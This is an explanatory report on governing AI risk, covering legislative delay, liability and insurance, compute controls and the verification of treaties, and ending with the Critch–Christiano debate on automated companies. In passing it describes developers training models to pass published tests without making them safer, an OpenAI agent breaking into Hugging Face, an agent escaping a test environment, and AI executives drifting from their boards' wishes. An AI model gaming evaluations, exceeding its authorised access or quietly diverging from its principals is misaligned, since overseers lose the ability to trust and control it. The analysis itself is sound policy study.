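*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, during which companies could release several generations of models.

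Legislators can shorten the delay by putting broad duties in the law and letting an agency write and revise the tests. However, an agency that can rewrite its tests every few months leaves companies less certain about what to build and gives lobbyists new tests to influence each time. Legislators can also grant emergency powers that start earlier. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost immediately.

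### Moving somewhere else

Companies can also move to avoid regulation. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, where the fatal crash happened 15 months later.

Companies gain much less by relocating when a rule depends on where they sell. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever its offices are. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would be foolish to give that up to avoid a possible fine of 3% of revenue. It might still leave if compliance delayed its products everywhere, or it might stay but release its newest models later in Europe than elsewhere.

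A rule about sales cannot easily control work done before a sale. If one country regulates internal testing strictly, a company could move its riskiest experiments abroad and still sell the finished model at home. The country could respond by making sales conditional on how the company tested the model, even abroad. To enforce that condition, the regulator would need access to foreign laboratories or trustworthy records from them, which would usually require another government's help.

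### Passing the test without being safe

A company can satisfy a rule on paper and leave the danger in place. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running. Researchers noticed the problem when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads, and in 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million vehicles had the software. An AI developer could likewise train a model until it passed the published tests, without making it safer in situations they don't cover.

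Regulators can make this harder by keeping some test questions secret, changing them often and monitoring systems after release. Evaluators who work inside a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would see more than its paperwork, but they might grow too friendly with its staff. A regulator could check auditors by giving them a system with a known flaw, much as an employer can plant errors to test its reviewers. Auditors who miss the flaw would have to lose their right to certify, because companies that choose their own auditors have reason to prefer those who find the fewest problems.

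## Liability and insurance

A company that expects to be held liable for harm has a reason to look for dangers no regulator has thought of. A regulator has to decide in advance which tests a company must pass, but a court can impose liability after the harm has happened. If an AI agent drains a stranger's bank account, the court can make the company behind it pay, even if the agent had passed every test.

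Without the threat of liability, harm to outsiders remains an externality. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model how this leads providers of AI agents to underinvest in safety. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, addresses this problem directly. Weil was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who thought that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place.

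### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm it causes only if it took less care than the court's standard. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two rules. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises the total cost, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

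Suppose a company sells payment agents, and a serious error costs outsiders $1 million. For each client, the yearly figures are:

| Precaution | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Automated checks | $20,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Automated checks and a human reviewer | $50,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $80,000 |

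With no liability, the company pays only for care, so it takes none. Under strict liability, it bears the total cost and chooses automated checks. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if the court accepts automated checks as sufficient, because the company can then spend $20,000 on them and owe nothing.

The two rules differ in how much business the company takes on. Suppose a client pays $35,000 for the service, which is its full value to them. Under strict liability the company would lose $25,000, so it turns the client away. Under negligence it would make $15,000, so it accepts the client, although the total cost exceeds the benefit by $25,000. With 1,000 such clients, there would be about 40 accidents a year, and no court would find anyone at fault. Shavell first developed this point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It matters for structural risk, which often arises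 because many companies do something acceptable too often.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot observe, such as how thoroughly a developer examined its training data. Its main weakness is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. Courts can refuse to compensate careless victims, but careful ones may still expose themselves to the risk too often. Shavell concludes that strict liability is better when limiting the injurer's activity is more important than limiting the victim's. This is usually the case when an AI agent harms strangers.

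American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are dangerous and uncommon. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would extend it to frontier AI development, as with blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Few companies train the most advanced models, so a court could agree, but it could also decide that the relevant activity is using AI, which is very common. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, thinks courts should stop requiring that the activity be uncommon. That seems right for AI, since wider use does not make a dangerous product safer.

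### How structural harms escape liability

Liability deters a company only if someone recognises the harm, can prove its cause, and finds a defendant who can pay. The Tempe crash met all three conditions, and Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks. Structural harms often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Companies may not report harms, and victims may not notice them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* illustrates the risk of underreporting with a May 2026 incident at the software repository RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Even a victim who notices a loss may find it too small to sue over. In one of Shavell's examples, a harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which cuts the chance to 1%. Suing costs 200, so nobody sues, and the injurer takes no care. If victims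 did sue, the expected cost to society would fall from 100 to 4. Class actions help by letting many victims share the cost of one case.

Some harms are not legal injuries. A clerk whose employer switches to AI agents may lose a career but normally has no claim against the agents' developer.

Proving the cause is harder still when there are many contributors. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is close to the one-actor test. If a hundred trading agents together crash a market, and removing any single agent would not have prevented the crash, each owner can truthfully say that its agent made no difference. Courts make exceptions, for example when two fires merge and either alone would have burned down the house. That exception does not fit the trading agents well, because no agent's contribution would have been enough to cause the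 crash alone.

Defendants also hold most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, points out in a model product liability bill that developers control the training data, test results and design records that show whether a model was reasonably safe, and that they routinely use contracts to shift liability to the businesses that buy their models. Tools for tracing agents can identify an owner, but the owner may be a small firm that built its product on someone else's model. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia whose medical chatbot runs on an American model and gives false advice. The company's own liability may be fairly clear, but the foreign developer's remains unsettled.

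Finally, a defendant may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected payment is only $20 million. It would refuse to spend $100 million on a precaution that removed the risk. Higher damages would not change its decision, because it could not pay them.

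### Dividing a loss among many companies

Courts can partly solve the problem of many contributors by dividing the damages among them, but how well this works depends on the method of division. Suppose ten firms run trading agents. Each firm without an automatic brake adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a crash that costs outsiders $1 billion. Each year, a brake costs $2 million and prevents $10 million in expected harm, so all ten firms should have one.

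If the firms are strictly liable and split the damages equally, each pays $100 million after a crash. A brake costs $2 million, but it reduces the expected payment of the firm that installs it by only $1 million, and the other nine firms get the rest of the benefit. This creates another prisoner's dilemma, in which no firm buys a brake and each expects to pay $10 million a year, even though all would be safe if each bought one.

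A negligence rule works better here if only the firms without brakes share the damages. One firm without a brake faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, and two such firms face a 2% chance of paying $500 million each. Each firm's expected payment is $10 million however many firms lack brakes, so each one buys a brake. But someone must first establish that a careful firm would have a brake, and in many structural harms nobody has breached an accepted standard. Regulators could set that standard, which is a good reason for using regulation and liability together.

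Joint and several liability lets victims collect full damages from any responsible company, which can then seek contributions from the others. This protects victims when some of the companies are bankrupt. But if the companies end up contributing equal shares, the incentives in the trading example don't change.

Market-share liability deals with harm that can't be traced to one company. In 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy to sue its makers without proving which one had made the pills. Each could owe damages in proportion to its share of the market. This is reasonable when the companies sell nearly identical products. It suits AI agents less well because they vary more, and a careful developer would pay as much per sale as a reckless one.

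Weil's argument is therefore strongest when one developer's system harms someone directly. When harm emerges from many ordinary decisions, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung are more persuasive, because liability may not deter anyone until a regulator sets a standard.

### Current law and proposals

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The European Union did adopt new product liability rules, which treat software, including AI, as a product and are due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, victims don't have to prove that the maker was negligent, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that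 the defect caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely.

These rules make claims easier to prove but still require a defect, and a trading agent that works as its maker intended may not have one. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data. Investors who lost only money in a crash could not use the rules.

The United States has no federal liability law specific to AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, told Congress that existing law will work well in some respects but may penalise the wrong people or leave victims uncompensated in others. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute that the system caused the harm at all, which is the better defence in most structural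 cases.

The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and, according to Hashim and colleagues, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That describes the Hugging Face intrusion well, but the act would probably not cover a market crash in which every agent did what its owner wanted.

Other proposals pull in different directions:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
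- The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has separate liability rules for developers and for those who deploy their systems, and would require foreign providers to register a legal representative. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that developers would be liable for failing to take reasonable care, and argues that the bill would hold back American AI.
- A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so that victims need not prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. It would also void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.
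- The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish safety protocols and transparency reports. A merely careless developer would escape, which removes much of the reason to be careful.

### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

None of these rules can make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such disasters. Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk before a disaster happens. When a system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, a court would order the developer to pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked, on top of compensating the victim.

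Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. The release also carries a 10% chance of a near-catastrophe that does $50 million of damage. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after a near-catastrophe, the developer can expect to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

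Current American law would not allow this. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they are 200 times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the right award is $100 billion by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second.

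A developer might also prevent near-catastrophes without preventing the catastrophe. If a filter cut the chance of a near-catastrophe from 10% to 1% but left the chance of a catastrophe unchanged, expected punitive damages would fall by 90%. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The proposed answer is to set the highest punitive damages for harms whose prevention would most reduce the uninsurable risk. An agent that breaks out of a test environment would then cost its developer far more than a chatbot that invents a legal citation. This is sensible, but courts would also have to estimate how much preventing each harm would reduce the uninsurable risk.

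### Compulsory insurance

A developer worth $2 billion cannot pay $10 billion in punitive damages, so Weil combines such damages with compulsory insurance. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed insurance requirements that would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

The insurance has to be compulsory because of the judgment-proof problem. A fair premium for the earlier 1% risk of $100 billion in damage would be $1 billion a year. Without insurance, the developer expects to lose only $20 million, so it would not buy full cover voluntarily. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to allow insurance against punitive damages, since Shavell notes that some American jurisdictions forbid it.

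Shavell shows that liability insurance preserves a company's incentive to be careful if the insurer can observe its precautions. In the payment example, a fully insured company would pay a premium of $100,000 per client without checks and $40,000 with automated ones, so it would spend $20,000 on the checks. If the insurer cannot observe the checks, full coverage would remove this incentive, but the insurer can preserve some of it by covering only part of the loss. With half the loss uninsured, automated checks would still save the company $30,000 in expected losses, more than the $20,000 they cost.

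### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that sets premiums by a company's precautions does some of a regulator's work. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could likewise demand tests, send inspectors and revise its conditions at each policy renewal, which is much faster than passing a law. Unlike an auditor, an insurer loses its own money if it misses a fault. Where insurance is compulsory, refusing to cover a model would keep it off the market.

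An insurer can also restore the incentives that shared damages weaken. If one insurer covered all ten trading firms, it would bear the whole cost of a crash. Each $2 million brake would save it $10 million in expected claims, so it would insist that every firm have one. An insurer covering three of the firms would still save $3 million per brake, more than its $2 million price, but an insurer covering only one would save $1 million and have no reason to insist. Broad cover therefore coordinates the firms, although an insurer that covers most of an industry can also overcharge it.

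The case against relying on insurers is strongest for catastrophes. Insurers price risks from past claims, and there are no past claims for an AI catastrophe. They also depend on losses being independent. If 1,000 clients each have a 4% chance of a $1 million accident, an insurer can expect around 40 claims in most years. If all the clients use the same model and any failure would affect them all at once, the insurer instead faces a 4% chance of 1,000 claims. With a $1 billion policy limit, an insurer also loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. And insurers, like auditors, may attract business by asking fewer questions.

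Tran, drawing on work by Louis Pauly, finds that private insurance works best when victims are easy to identify and losses easy to measure. Major insurers are already piloting cover for losses from chatbots' false statements. Financial crises and environmental damage have proved much harder to insure, and many structural AI harms resemble them. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent harms its customers cannot be sued for.

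For larger losses, Tran looks to compensation schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents, in which governments sometimes pay what private insurers cannot. American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share any accident costs above that coverage, up to a legal limit, so each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. An AI fund could pay victims without making them prove which company was at fault. But Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI risks when the public benefit is less clear than that of vaccines. If every developer contributed the same amount, the fund would still compensate victims, but it would give a reckless developer no reason to change.

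## Compute governance and international agreements

Fines, lawsuits and insurance rules work poorly against a developer in another country, which may have no offices or customers within a regulator's reach. But any developer that wants to train a leading AI model needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Compute governance makes use of this dependence. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power.)

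### Why chips suit regulation

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the standard case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Chips are detectable because large-scale training takes a big data centre and a lot of electricity. They are excludable because sellers can withhold them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from anyone. Officials can also count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply. For example, only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

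California's transparency law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations, or simple calculations, to train a model. A good chip from 2023 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need 29 days to reach that threshold. The chips would use roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. A government can find such a site from satellite images or a power company's records, but is very unlikely to find a clever algorithm on someone's laptop.

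### From reporting to a limit on training

Reporting thresholds are the mildest control. A developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute must give the government information or do extra safety work. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶. Thresholds don't stop anyone from training a model, but they help regulators identify the few developers to watch.

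Developers can also rent chips from cloud providers, so some governments want providers to check their customers, as banks do. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop companies from evading export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that data centres also need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The licence requirement covers a Chinese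 company's subsidiary in Singapore, but it may miss a front company with no formal parent in China, or a customer that divides its work among several providers so that none supplies a significant amount.

The United States uses export controls to ban sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In early December, congressional leaders cleared three chip-export bills to be added to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One would ban sales of Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months.

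Smugglers can defeat export controls, so another chip-security bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. The signal method relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

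Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them. The physics is simple, so the requirements are probably feasible. But a chip's location does not show who is renting it or what it is computing.

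The strongest measure would be for governments to forbid training runs above a set size, or allow them only after a safety review. This would directly weaken the incentive to race, because a developer at the limit could not get ahead by using more chips. The limit would have to bind every country with enough chips to exceed it.

### How well these controls fit AI in 2026

A fixed threshold covers less each year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed halves every eight months, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train will take an eighth as many after two years, and its developer will no longer have to report it in California. The threshold still applies to the leading developers, who use the most compute, so it is better for giving early warning of new dangers than for containing old ones.

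Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models. If a rule stops one company from releasing a dangerous model, another developer may release a free one with similar abilities within the year, unless the rule also binds that developer. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it, for instance to fix the software flaws that such a model would find.

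Developers also use much of their compute after the initial training run, first for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and then to let finished models reason for longer or work in large teams. California counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold but not ordinary use. A company could stay below a training limit and make up part of the lost capability by running its model for longer. It could also spread this work over many sites, because separate copies of a model need to exchange little data.

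Export controls and location checks work better here, because a company with fewer chips has less compute for every purpose. But they depend on a few companies dominating the supply. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. The United States cannot license or track advanced chips that China makes itself. Export controls may therefore slow China now but leave the United States with less to offer in a later agreement.

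### When two states would keep an agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an international agreement may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls and very strong security around its models. That lead appears small, since open-weight models are only months behind.

An agreement has to hold even though each side is tempted to cheat, whether diplomats or AI systems negotiate it. The earlier payoff table for two developers also works for two states, with 3 each for shared caution, 1 each for shared recklessness, and 5 for a state that is reckless alone. No authority above the states can fine a state that cheats, but they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the other later.

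Suppose each state stays cautious as long as the other does, and becomes reckless for good after a breach. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

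Neither state can make a harsher threat in this game, because the other can always secure a payoff of 1 by being reckless. So the agreement fails if either state cares less than half as much about the next round as about this one.

Even a patient government's δ may fall below the minimum of 0.5, because δ also depends on whether there will be a next round. If officials think there is a 60% chance that somebody will win the AI race for good before the next round, δ is at most 0.4. The minimum would also rise, from 0.5 to 0.78, if a lone reckless state gained 10 instead of 5.

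Slow detection also makes the condition harder to meet. If a state can cheat for *k* rounds before the other notices, it collects 5 in each round, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds before the other state notices | Minimum weight on the next round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

Unreliable detection has a similar effect. If inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a cheat in each round, the minimum weight is 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.8 for a one-in-four chance.

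Permanent retaliation is also dangerous when inspectors can make mistakes, since one false alarm would end the agreement. States could forgive a breach after two rounds of retaliation, but the minimum discount factor would then be 0.62 even with immediate detection. One round of retaliation would not deter a state that discounts the future at all. Fast and accurate verification therefore lets impatient states make agreements and punish breaches less severely.

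### What inspectors could see

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines how to find AI chips, how to check that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and how to confirm that reported safety tests are genuine. It uses training compute as a stand-in for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define a limit on danger directly.

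Finding the chips would rely on sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Inside a declared data centre, inspectors could use compute accounting, which compares the number of operations needed for the owner's declared work with the number the chips could have performed. If the chips could have performed 10²⁶ operations in a month and the declared work explains only 60% of them, the owner would have to explain the rest. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared tasks. If 1% of the tasks are false, 300 reruns have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

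Verification faces technical obstacles, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines ways around several of them. The same model can give slightly different results from the same input, so an accurate record may not match a rerun. Duplicate operations complicate the accounting. A manufacturer could also build hidden circuits into a chip to make it report false data.

The proposal combines six layers of verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protected whistleblowing. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. As with several overseers of one AI agent, that figure assumes that the layers fail independently. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices.

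| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales | Where the large data centres are | What the chips are computing, and small sites |
| Monitoring devices and reruns | A secret training run at a declared site | Undeclared chips, and more efficient ways to train |
| Supervised safety tests | Whether the developer tested the model it reported on | Dangers the tests do not cover |
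| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and false records | Anything insiders are too frightened to report |

States would also worry that inspectors might steal their models or learn about military projects. A monitoring device could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a data centre had followed the rules. Both sides would then have to trust the device, so both would probably want to help design it.

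### Ozone and missiles

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, relied mainly on governments to report how much they produced and traded. It also changed their incentives. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes.

Scientists could check countries' reports under the Montreal Protocol against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 they announced that one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been declining more slowly than expected since about 2012, and they later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The protocol survived about six years of undetected cheating, partly because the violators were factories saving money on foam insulation rather than a government seeking an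 advantage over its rivals. A state that secretly trained an AI model for six years might gain far more, and outsiders couldn't detect the training by sampling the air.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, also signed in 1987, is closer to the AI case because the United States and the Soviet Union were military rivals. They agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left.

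Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. No court could settle the dispute or impose a penalty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. As in a repeated game, the only real enforcement was the threat that a breach by one side would free the other.

The missile treaty is encouraging because rivals accepted inspectors at the gates of secret factories. But those inspectors were looking for banned objects they could count and measure, whereas most AI chips do harmless work, and a chip used for harmful work looks the same. A limit on AI training would need inspections at least as intrusive. It could also borrow the Montreal Protocol's trade rule by denying advanced chips to countries that refused to join, but this would work only while the members controlled the supply.

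### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far put much less than this in writing. Their written commitments come from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of outcomes, which includes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House fact sheet has the same two items. According to the White House, both sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI.

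Neither the U.S. nor China has publicly explained what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network during a test, much as OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, a quick message might prevent retaliation. But the channel does not reduce either country's incentive to race.

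Officials have described wider plans. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

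After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It would also be very hard to verify, because a foreign government cannot see whether an officer approved a strike, let alone whether the officer had time to judge it.

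Trump's statements suggest little interest in binding limits. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Chips are also a source of conflict. The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips on the day Trump left for Asia. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction over the restrictions. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

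Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more ambitious plan to the UN Security Council in September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways for governments to verify one another's commitments, and finally add a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts instead, probably because alerts require no inspections or limits on either side.

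### Who would control the chips

Anyone who controls the chips has power over everyone who needs them. Sastry and colleagues themselves say that compute governance makes it possible to influence who builds which AI systems, and when. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, argued that control by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI. His company had experienced this directly when its staff tried to use closed American models to defend against OpenAI's agent. The models' safeguards blocked them, and they turned to an open model from China.

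Supporters of compute governance can reply that a few companies and governments already control the supply of chips, so rejecting public rules would leave that power with them. A high threshold would exempt most developers. An agreement could also share the power among countries. Inspectors could come from several countries, and monitoring devices could report violations without giving any government the ability to switch off another's chips. Countries that accepted limits could receive computing power in return, much as the ozone fund paid for substitutes.

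This is a good reply where several countries share control of the verification, but a poor defence of export controls, under which one government decides who may buy chips and openly seeks an advantage over a rival. The reply will also become less convincing as the same AI abilities require less compute. At the rate supposed earlier, regulators who wanted to keep covering those abilities would have to cut their threshold to an eighth in two years and a sixty-fourth in four. Rules written for a handful of enormous data centres would then begin to cover universities and small companies.

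## Would faithful AI agents still produce collective harm?

Governments would have less need for treaties, new liability rules and limits on computing power if better delegation alone could prevent most structural harm. Suppose every AI agent understands what its principal wants and does it well, and many such agents meet in a market, on a road or in a military crisis. Most of the harm should stop if poor delegation caused it, but much of it should continue if competition did, because each agent will faithfully pursue interests that clash with other people's.

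### Companies that run themselves

Andrew Critch, who co-developed the delegation scheme, expected the harm to continue. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes software that at first assists managers and eventually runs whole companies. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so almost all of them automate. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

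Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate instead of being left behind, and countries with loose rules boom until stricter countries relax theirs. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out its steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold one person back. He also gives the race between AI teams as an example.

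The story passes the one-actor test for structural risk because replacing any one company would not change the ending. But Critch wrote it to make that point, so it can only illustrate his idea.

### Disobedient companies or a failed bargain

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in the discussion that followed why these companies would stop serving their shareholders. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would automate just as fully and produce just as efficiently, then spend the proceeds on what they wanted, which presumably includes breathable air. Its AI chief executive would also tell the board where things were heading. Christiano concluded that the story depends on AI systems being misaligned with their owners, which is the problem that better delegation is supposed to fix.

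Critch answered that the boards fail to reach a bargain. Each company's AI chief executive follows its board's instructions throughout. At first it checks its decisions with the board, but these meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they cannot arrange this, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

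Christiano considered such a system a clear case of misalignment, because it keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board really wants. His disagreement with Critch was partly about the meaning of "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned". A system that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time has almost no chance of making a million right decisions in a row.

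They also disagreed about how much a competitor loses by looking after people. Christiano thought the loss was very small. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income and one group reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is closer to a third. Critch replied that small advantages can still add up. If a slightly more ruthless business culture makes one country faster, its rival will copy that culture, and each step may be too small to alarm a regulator.

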